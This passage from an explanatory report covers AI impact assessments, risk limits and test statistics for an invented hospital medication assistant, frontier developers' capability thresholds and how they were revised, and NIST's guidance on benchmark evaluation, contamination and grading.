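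The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal human resources agency, applied the same reasoning to hiring in August 2026. It advised that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM holds that the decision has a separate justification if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning. Its chief information officer said some agencies had been "overly cautious". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates will pretty clearly influence who gets the job.

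OPM's argument works only if the review is independent. An official with 300 applications will probably read the recommended ones most closely, in which case the AI has already shaped the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be harder to evade but would also cover many trivial tools.

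Agencies have made little use of formal waivers. FedScoop's April survey named the Department of Energy as one of the few agencies with one in use. The department waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. According to Langevin, the Department of Labor and a small justice agency said in their compliance plans that they expected to issue no waivers. These low numbers offer limited reassurance, because an agency doesn't need a waiver for a use it decides is not high-impact.

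Outside checks on these decisions are slow. In early 2026, the Small Business Administration told the public that it had no high-impact AI uses. In September, its inspector general concluded that the agency needed better classifications for such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

### Whether assessments change anything

The federal figures are counts of completed fields and withdrawn systems. They do not show whether the assessments made the remaining systems safer, and there is little research on that question.

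Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, studied 38 university students working in teams. The students took on roles such as product manager, and each team completed one of three existing impact assessment forms for an imagined generative AI system. Questionnaires before and after gave preliminary evidence that the exercise changed how risky the students thought such systems were and how much responsibility they assigned to AI experts. The students also doubted whether the forms could help them foresee and reduce harm. Because every team completed a form, the study cannot separate the effect of the forms from that of an hour's discussion.

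Giving developers better cues may help them identify harms. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built a tool called Farsight, which shows developers news reports of relevant AI incidents and suggests possible harms while they write instructions for a language model. In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. Identifying more harms is useful, but it is only the first step, and neither study followed a real product to see whether its developers fixed anything.

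Involving the people affected should bring in knowledge that developers lack, but its effect depends on what organisers let participants decide. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. They found that most projects consulted people about their preferences but left the important decisions to the designers. At the hospital, patients might choose the wording of the welcome screen without being told that the phone line could lose a pharmacist.

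### When the builders fill in the form

Critics object that an assessment easily becomes a form that the system's developers fill in to get approval. The developers know the system best, but they have spent months on it and want it released. They are also likely to still have the blind spots that led to its faults.

The usual safeguard is a review by someone who did not develop the system. NIST recommends that a team independent of design and development, inside or outside the organisation, assess the impacts. The Biden administration assigned the review to an agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board, whereas OMB now accepts any reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system. The reviewer's comments must reach the official who accepts the risk, which makes it harder for that official to claim ignorance later. But the reviewer has the same employer as the developers, and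 OMB does not give the reviewer a veto.

Publication lets outsiders look for gaps, as journalists did with the federal inventories. This is harder when a department publishes only a label and a sentence of explanation.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed a stronger arrangement in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment: A Case Study in Healthcare* (2022). The institute designed it for companies and researchers seeking medical images from a planned National Health Service database. Applicants would write their own assessment, discuss it with a panel of patients and members of the public, and revise it. A committee would read the revised version before deciding whether to release the data. Applicants would have a strong reason to take the panel seriously, because the committee could refuse them the data. However, the process is slow, needs paid staff, and depends on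 someone controlling a resource that the applicants want.

The hospital controls such a resource, the contract that the software company wants. It could have the company draft the assessment, ask a pharmacist from another hospital to review it, and pay a few recent patients and carers to go through the table row by row. The company would have to answer their objections in writing before the executives signed.

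### Which impacts count

Governments disagree about which effects belong in an assessment. Canada's impact levels include effects on the sustainability of ecosystems. Under Article 27, EU deployers consider harm to people's fundamental rights, so their assessments would not normally cover a system's electricity use. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticised the 2024 US rules for concentrating on effects on individuals and playing down the wider system in which agencies use AI. The last row of the hospital's table shows the difficulty, because longer waits on the phone line could harm many patients even though nobody makes a decision about any one of them.

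The guidance may be weak even where everyone agrees that an impact counts. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog, compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. GAO found that, as of January 2026, the guidance did not fully address eight of them.

The sharpest dispute is over NIST's framework. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from it, saying this would protect free speech and keep ideology out of AI. One can reasonably argue that a standards agency should not encourage companies to police contested claims, but staff who work from a checklist tend to overlook what it leaves out.

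The effect would vary by subject. The hospital would still test for wrong advice about a missed dose, because that is an error whether or not anyone calls it misinformation. Unlawful discrimination would also remain a concern. OMB's memo, from the same administration, tells agencies to describe any information in their data about legally protected groups and to plan for reducing such discrimination. The subjects most likely to be dropped are environmental harms and inequalities that break no law, such as worse service for patients without a smartphone.

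NIST is still revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which remains online. It still lists the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, and still warns of inequitable outcomes. NIST spent 18 months on version 1.0, with contributions from more than 240 organisations. The playbook, which contains the detailed advice on MAP 5, will change only after the framework does.

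## Setting risk limits before testing

An impact assessment estimates how much harm a system might do, but someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. Risk tolerance is the amount and kind of risk an organisation will accept in pursuing its aims. A risk limit expresses that tolerance in a form testers can check, such as a maximum failure rate.

In the risk tolerance section of its playbook (MAP 1.5), NIST tells organisations to identify a maximum risk above which they will not deploy a system, or will withdraw one already in use. They should start from their sector's existing limits, if it has any. Otherwise, they should set their own for each source of risk, such as safety, finance and reputation. A hospital might accept a one-in-five chance of wasting its licence fee, but only a much smaller chance of injuring a patient.

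Article 9 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the providers have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The Act sets no numerical thresholds, and Buscemi and colleagues point out that many of its provisions need case-by-case interpretation. Providers therefore have to choose their own thresholds and be ready to defend them.

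### Why the limit comes first

Suppose the hospital in the invented case tests the assistant without setting a limit and finds four dangerous answers in 3,000, after the managers have already announced a launch date. Someone will point out that one of the four questions was oddly worded, that pharmacists make mistakes too, and that a 99.87% safety rate sounds excellent. Each point may be fair, but nobody can tell whether the hospital would have accepted it before seeing the result. If the executives had written down a limit of 1 in 1,000 before testing, they would have to argue openly for changing it.

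NIST advises keeping these decisions independent of vested interests. The operations director saves money if the assistant launches, and the software company gets paid. The chief pharmacist is a better choice to propose the limit because they would have to deal with the injuries.

Whoever sets the limit also has to set how many attempts the company gets. At 95% confidence, a system exactly at the limit passes by luck 5% of the time. If the company makes trivial changes and retakes the test until it has taken it ten times, with fresh questions each time, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

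Sometimes staff cannot set a sensible limit because they cannot estimate the risk at all, and NIST accepts this as a possible reason for a no-go decision. Applying this reason strictly would rule out almost anything new. A no-go decision seems most reasonable when staff don't know how large a severe harm could be and no small, supervised trial could show them.

### Likelihood-severity matrices

Many organisations express their risk tolerance as a coloured grid. Rows show how likely a harm is, columns show how severe it is, and the colour of each cell gives the response: green to accept the risk, amber to reduce it, and red to stop. The hospital could make a grid from the ratings in its impact assessment by assigning a colour to each combination of likelihood and severity.

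Risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analyzed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is that very different risks share a cell. The hospital calls a harm rare if staff expect it less than once a year, so a fatal error expected every 13 months gets the same rating as one expected every 50 years.

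A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose "moderate" means up to seven days of illness and "severe" means more. One fault causes eight days of illness twice a year, or 16 days a year. Another causes six days of illness 11 times a year, or 66 days a year. Both are "occasional", so the matrix ranks the eight-day fault higher, although the other does about four times as much harm. Severe harms are commonly rarer than mild ones, and Cox showed that in such cases a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

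Risk matrices remain popular because they are quick to use and people without specialist training, such as a receptionist, can question the ratings. They also distinguish very high risks from very low ones fairly well. The hospital can reasonably use a matrix to identify which harms need a numerical limit, as long as nobody treats the matrix's colours as the limits themselves.

### From acceptable injuries to a failure rate

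In the impact assessment, hospital staff assumed 1,000 questions a year about blood thinners and a one-in-ten chance of a serious bleed or clot when a patient acts on a dangerously wrong answer. At worst, they thought, four in five patients would act without checking. Suppose the executives use that pessimistic figure and will accept at most one such injury in ten years. The highest acceptable failure rate, *p*, follows from

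1,000 × *p* × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1,

which gives 0.00125, or 1 in 800. They tighten this to 1 in 1,000 and apply it to questions about all medicines.

The number means little until someone defines a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. The hospital counts an answer as a failure if following it could put the patient in hospital, including when the answer is accurate but omits a vital warning.

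Referrals to the phone line need a rule too. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands over to a person. That makes sense for a single answer, but an assistant that referred every question would succeed every time by this measure and still be useless. The hospital therefore limits referrals to 15% of the questions that fall within the assistant's purpose.

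### How many tests the limit needs

With no failures in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. Setting the bound at 0.001 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The company's earlier test of 300 questions was a tenth of the necessary size. A pharmacist who takes two minutes to mark each answer would need about 100 hours to mark 2,995 answers.

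A rule that allows no failures can also reject good systems. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 answers has a failure rate one-tenth of the limit, yet it has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests. A longer test that allows a few failures makes such rejections less likely while keeping the same 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
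|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | About 4,700 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 97% | 39% |

The hospital has to pick a row before it starts testing. If it plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 4,700 questions, the chance that a system exactly at the limit will pass rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

An assistant that passes the test can still give dangerous answers. One exactly at the limit would give about 20 a year if it answered 20,000 questions a year. If 12 hospitals of the same size shared it, they would ask 20,000 questions a month and get about 20 dangerous answers every month. The executives should see those figures before they sign.

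Some industries set risk limits too strict to confirm by testing. Civil aviation authorities expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours, and confirming that directly would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers rely on backup systems and on analysing how each part can fail. Nobody can yet analyse a language model that way, so a hospital that wanted a limit of one in a million would have to get most of its safety from something other than the model, such as fixed wording approved by pharmacists.

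### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the company produces 3,000 questions by writing 100 and rewording each one 30 times. If the leaflet behind one question is out of date, all 30 versions will probably fail together, so the test provides much less information than 3,000 independent questions would. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.2, the design effect is 6.8. The 3,000 tests are then equivalent to about 440 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.7%.

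Dependence also weakens a popular safeguard the company might use, which is a second AI model that checks each answer. Suppose the assistant makes a dangerous error once in 100 answers and the checker misses one error in 100. Multiplying these rates to get one undetected error in 10,000 answers would be valid only if the two models failed independently, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A checker that shares the assistant's misconception about warfarin will approve the wrong answer.

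The questions must also resemble a random sample of real use. Even then, the overall result can miss a danger confined to one subject. Only 5% of patients' questions concern blood thinners, so a random sample of 2,995 would include about 150 of them. If all 150 answers are safe, the upper bound for blood thinners is still 2%. Under the pessimistic assumptions above, that could mean 1.6 serious injuries a year, but the executives agreed to a limit of one in ten years. To show that answers about blood thinners meet that limit, the hospital needs about 2,995 questions on that subject alone.

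Marking errors matter as well. If pharmacists overlook one dangerous answer in five, the test needs about 3,750 answers marked safe instead of 2,995. And the result applies only to the configuration that the hospital tested. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt or tool and retesting whatever it affects. (More elaborate statistical models can account for some of these problems, but they cannot supply questions that nobody asked.)

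### Comparing with current practice

An organisation can require a new system to do at least as well as whatever people use now, instead of setting a fixed rate. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This approach is appealing because rejecting a system that outperforms the alternative can lead to avoidable deaths. But the comparison needs a baseline, and the Act uses an idealised driver whose accident rate nobody has measured directly.

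The hospital could measure its own baseline by reviewing recorded calls. Suppose it finds that pharmacists on the phone line give a dangerous answer once in 200 calls. The pharmacists may get harder questions than the assistant would, so a fair test would put the same questions to both. If the assistant's true rate were 1 in 400, each side would need to answer about 9,400 questions for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

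A lower error rate can also leave the number of errors unchanged if people ask more questions. With 4,000 calls a year, the pharmacists would give about 20 dangerous answers. The assistant would also give about 20 if it answered 20,000 questions and one answer in 1,000 was dangerous. Whether patients are safer then depends on how they previously handled the other 16,000 questions, which was probably by guessing or searching the internet.

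AI developers sometimes argue that a model adds relatively little to the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this marginal risk analysis. The argument may be true of each model even as the total risk keeps rising. When it plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

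### Capability thresholds

A failure rate is a poor limit for the risk that a general-purpose model helps someone make a biological weapon, because one success could be a catastrophe and nobody can draw a random sample of attackers. Developers of the most capable models therefore use capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

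The table compares three developers' frameworks with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. The entry for Google DeepMind describes the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

| Framework | Example of a threshold | What reaching it triggers | Who decides, and who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, red-teaming and tighter security | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk reports; the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust |
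| OpenAI | High: a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open new ones | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | The company's leaders decide, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | A model gives substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | Security measures, and a written safety case before release | Google's internal governance bodies |
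| EU code | The developer defines its own tiers of risk | The developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | The developer, which must record its reasons and send changes to the EU's AI Office |

When a model reaches a threshold, its developer usually adds safeguards rather than halting. Anthropic's policy promises to delay development if the company has a significant lead in highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk and it has not matched them. The company can also pause at other times. It paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

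A capability threshold doesn't work if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that automates AI research. The company considers it crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it crossed if AI progress reaches double its usual pace, automation is probably the cause, and further acceleration seems likely. Double pace means two normal years of progress in one year. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double pace would be equivalent to a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase.

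Measuring the pace is much harder than defining it. METR, an evaluation organisation, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the speed-up had not reached 2. No measurement of research progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

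On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Acting on a forecast makes sense, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research is done. But Zinner points out that readers don't have enough of the forecasting evidence to check the conclusion.

### Changes to the thresholds

Companies write these limits themselves and can revise them, sometimes shortly before they would apply. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This is plausible,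 but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had argued it a year before the release.

In February 2026, Anthropic made a larger change. It had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. GovAI gives the change qualified support, preferring honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react.

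The main drawback is that outsiders can no longer point to a threshold at which Anthropic has promised to stop. The checks on further changes are also limited. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Anthropic also revised its definition of the automated research threshold in April and July 2026, just as its models were approaching it. The company described the April revision as mostly a clarification and acknowledged in July that the threshold had been hard to define.

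OpenAI cut its levels to two in 2025 and stopped tracking persuasion, saying it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework that year. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague. The threshold depends on a model automating the work, so a model could greatly strengthen human attackers without reaching it.

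OpenAI has since given a model its highest rating for the first time, classing Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There is also a dispute about who does the assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company denies.

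A developer learns most about a threshold when a real model approaches it, so some late changes are inevitable. The developer is then in a similar position to the hospital's executives when they reconsider their limit after seeing four dangerous answers. The change may be right, but someone who gains nothing from the launch should have to approve it.

### The EU code's rules on accepting risk

The EU code turns this kind of self-imposed limit into a procedure. For each systemic risk, a developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model has reached. The developer explains why each tier marks an acceptable or unacceptable risk and adds a safety margin for uncertainty in the tests and safeguards. If it judges a risk unacceptable, it must either add protections and reassess the risk, or restrict, withhold or withdraw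 the model.

The obligation not to proceed is firmer than Anthropic's own plans, but the developer still sets the risk limit. A company with lenient risk tiers could follow every step and release a model that a more cautious competitor would hold back, unless the AI Office challenged its reasons.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, also leaves the design of risk practices to companies. Companies disclose their practices and the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims, as *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislators to go further by requiring risk assessment, testing and audits, and by setting speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Legislators would have to define such a limit precisely enough to enforce it,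 and Anthropic has revised its own definition twice this year.

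## Planning tests and running automated evaluations

The hospital in the invented case has a list of harms and a limit of one dangerous answer in 1,000. It now needs a test plan, which records what staff will measure, how they will measure it and how they will interpret each possible result. Staff should finish the plan before running any tests, for the same reason that the executives set the limit first.

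### From a risk to a test plan

The worst harm in the hospital's impact assessment is a bleed or clot after wrong advice about a missed dose of a blood thinner. To plan a test for it, staff start with the objective, which is the decision the result will inform. The executives want to know whether the answers about missed doses meet the limit, and testing that takes thousands of questions. A few hundred might be enough if they only wanted to pick the more helpful of two assistants.

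Next, staff define the concept they want to measure, which evaluators call the construct. "Safe" is too vague, because two pharmacists could mark the same answer differently. The hospital can instead measure the share of answers that meet the definition of failure it wrote for its risk limit.

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends measuring the parts of a construct separately. To answer a missed-dose question, the assistant has to find the medicine in the discharge letter, work out how late the dose is and pick the approved wording. A single score would not show which step failed.

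Staff then choose a method. Automated benchmarks work best for structured, stable tasks with answers that someone can verify, and less well for subjective tasks or those that involve people, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. A program can therefore check whether the assistant used the approved wording, but finding out whether patients act on a wrong answer requires patients. (Studies of how much AI helps people do a task, known as uplift studies, also need people. NIST is taking comments on a draft about them until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).)

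The rest of the plan covers data, scoring and analysis. Three of the hospital's entries might look like this:

| Risk | Concept to measure | Method and data | Scoring | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice on a missed dose of a blood thinner | Share of answers that could put the patient in hospital | Automated run of about 3,000 new questions with invented discharge letters | An AI grader flags suspect answers, and pharmacists mark those plus a sample of the rest | Pass only with no failures |
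| A carer learns of a medicine the patient kept private | Share of carers' conversations that reveal it | Automated run of 500 invented conversations | A program searches for the medicine's generic and brand names | Failure rate with a 95% interval, separately for direct and indirect requests |
| Too many referrals to the phone line | Share of questions within the assistant's purpose that it refers | Automated run of 1,000 questions on all medicines | A program looks for the phone number, and staff check a sample | Compare with the 15% limit |

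The plan should also record what staff will not measure, and why. These tests will not show whether patients understand the answers, whether real discharge letters are correct or what happens to waiting times on the phone line. Without that record, an executive who sees three passes may assume that somebody checked everything else.

Many published tests are weak on the second step, establishing construct validity, which means defining what a test measures and showing that it does measure it. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and found weaknesses in how their makers defined concepts, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

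The US National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) ran into this problem when it tested whether language models steer home buyers by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) attributes the problem to a lack of benchmarks designed to detect such discrimination, rather than to faults in any single benchmark. A model could therefore score well on every available test and still discriminate. NFHA wants NIST to tell evaluators in high-stakes fields to test explicitly for unequal treatment and unequal outcomes. For the hospital, this would mean repeating the same medicine questions with different patient names and comparing the answers.

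### The TEVV-Athlon framework

NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2, August 2026) organises several such tests into one assessment. Its four stages are "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate" (Marks, 2026, *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*).

The framework's product is an assessment, also called a TEVV-Athlon. NIST says it uses Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts of interest. A UMBC notice, *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*, describes Blocks as "targeted measurement domains". Roughly, an Event is an occasion when someone uses the system, and a Tool is an instrument for collecting or marking the results.

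In the first stage, the hospital's executives would state what they need to know, such as whether patients on blood thinners get safe, usable advice. In the second stage, staff would define Blocks for medicine safety, privacy and referrals, then create the Events and Tools. The automated run of 3,000 questions could be one Event, and an afternoon when former patients try the assistant could be another. The Tools might include the AI grader, the pharmacists' marking sheet and a questionnaire. One Event can provide data for several Blocks, as the automated run does for medicine safety and referrals.

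Staff would run the Events in the third stage and interpret the results together in the fourth. The assistant might give no dangerous answers in the automated run, while four of 20 former patients misread a correct answer and say they would take a double dose. Averaging the two results would be meaningless. The safety Block would have failed, and the hospital would have learned that the wording is the problem.

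According to Marks, the draft warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. If the software company's payment depends on the score for missed doses, its engineers will work on missed doses and may neglect food and storage. NIST's answer is to combine several methods, including real-world testing.

The framework has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, considers this flexibility a strength, because organisations can become very good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. But it also lets an organisation choose Events it expects to pass, so the hospital should probably have its independent reviewer approve the plan as well as read the results. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

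### Choosing a benchmark

The most detailed US guidance on planning automated evaluations is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark tests of language models. CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests advanced AI models, released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers three stages: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

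AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. NIST's list of the centre's news showed no final version in early December 2026, and the International Network's July guide links to the draft. The guide builds on AI 800-2 and adds advice for outside evaluators who use existing tests.

The International Network advises evaluators to survey the public benchmarks first and write down what each one claims to measure. They should read some of the questions where they can. They should then record whether each benchmark measures the construct they want to test, measures something related, or predicts an outcome they care about.

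The hospital might consider HealthBench, a public set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. The conversations relate to the hospital's purpose, but they don't include its discharge letters or its rule about referring dose changes. HealthBench could help the software company choose an underlying model, but the hospital needs its own questions to validate the assistant. The International Network's guide doesn't cover how to build new evaluations.

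A benchmark also has to be the right difficulty. When the best models all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and no longer helps to rank them. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, now lists GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that was a standard test of leading models, under "Legacy Evaluations". Harder questions make it possible to rank the models again, but evaluators don't always need a ranking. If every candidate model answered every missed-dose question safely, the hospital couldn't use the test to choose between them, but the result would still be very good news.

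Contamination is harder to spot. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, so a high score may partly reflect memory. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looked for this in a popular benchmark for fixing software bugs. The researchers gave models only a bug's description, with no access to the code, and asked which file contained the bug. The models were right up to 76% of the time for projects in the benchmark but at most 53% for projects outside it, which suggests that they had memorised some of the benchmark's projects.

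An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping the questions or answers private. NIST is trying to do this on a larger scale with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched on 24 July (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the unseen data in a closed environment. NIST then publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

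AITE began with three tests and results from a single model. According to Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, the tests cover image analysis in three fields, including quantum science. NIST plans to expand AITE in four phases towards hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields, but the timing depends on capacity and interest. A hospital could in principle contribute medical questions, but NIST will choose early datasets partly by how easy they are to add.

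Testing on unseen data also does not improve construct validity. If the secret questions are about the wrong thing, even an accurate score will not measure what the evaluators intended to measure.

### Fixing the prompts and settings

The same model can score quite differently depending on how evaluators run it, so they set the details in an evaluation protocol. The International Network takes three design principles from NIST's draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control.

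To get comparable results, evaluators must always mark every system by the same rules, but they don't always need to use the same prompts, because instructions that suit one model may confuse another. If the hospital wants to compare two finished assistants, it should leave each company's instructions in place and send both the same patient questions.

Making a test resemble real use affects most of its other settings. Many models have an adjustable reasoning effort, which is how much they work through a problem before answering. Higher effort generally improves performance but costs more. A laboratory's published score at maximum effort is therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant will perform when the company runs it at low effort to keep replies within five seconds. The hospital should test the assistant at the effort setting that will be used for patients, with every filter switched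 on.

A model's abilities can also differ materially depending on which company hosts it. One host may limit how much text the model accepts, or compress the model to save money, while still offering it under the same name. If the hospital's assistant reads only the first two pages of a discharge letter, for example, it may miss a medicine on page three.

Evaluators also decide how many times to ask each question and how to combine the answers. Suppose the assistant gets a question right 70% of the time. Under a measure called pass@5, evaluators ask it five times and count a success if any answer is correct, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. If all five answers have to be correct, the chance is 0.7⁵, or 17%. A programmer who can run five candidate solutions and keep the one that works may reasonably care about pass@5. A patient gets one answer and can't tell whether it is good,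 so the hospital should report 70%.

### Unreliability between runs

Repeated runs show how consistent a system is, which an average score does not. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises research on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Researchers at the university tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. The same agent often produced different outcomes when given the same task under the same conditions.

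Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service timing out, but failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers used a limited set of benchmarks and call these findings preliminary. The figures support measuring reliability separately from accuracy, but they are not estimates for current systems because the models tested are at least a year old.

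For the hospital, the pattern of failures matters as much as their number. An assistant that always fails on the same 20 questions is fairly easy to repair, since pharmacists can find the faulty leaflets or send those questions to the phone line. One that fails on a different 20 each time leaves them nothing specific to fix. The hospital should ask each question several times, in several wordings, and keep the result for every attempt. (These repeats don't count as extra independent questions when staff check the risk limit.)

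Errors in the benchmark can also distort these measures. The Princeton team found wrong answer keys in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. An agent that was confident and correct looked overconfident when the key was wrong. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, nearly all the agents scored better on predicting their own success.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

A poor prompt can make a capable model look weak. Evaluators therefore adjust the instructions, format and settings until the model performs at the level they want to measure, a process called capability elicitation. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, because a developer that underestimates what its model can do may release it with too few safeguards. The hospital's software company uses elicitation to find the instructions that work best before it freezes the product.

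Evaluators risk tuning the prompt to the test. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of the assistant's instructions, each with a true accuracy of 90%. On 100 questions, chance alone moves a score by about three points in either direction. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will probably score near 95%, and the company will report an improvement that doesn't exist.

The International Network calls the failure to use separate data for tuning and final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests three sets with no questions in common:

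- **Exploratory set:** two to five questions, for trying things out by hand.
- **Tuning set:** 70–80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings.
- **Evaluation set:** 20–30% of the questions, for the final result only. Evaluators should not look at it during tuning.

These percentages don't suit the hospital. Its limit requires about 3,000 questions in the evaluation set, and if those were 20–30% of the total, pharmacists would have to write 10,000 to 15,000 questions in total. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. A few hundred questions would probably be enough for tuning. The hospital should write the evaluation set itself and keep it from the company, which has an interest in a good score.

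### Checking an AI grader against people

A program can check multiple-choice answers, but grading free-text answers requires reading them. Evaluators increasingly use a second language model with a marking guide to do this. The International Network recommends checking the grader's marks against human judgements on a representative sample.

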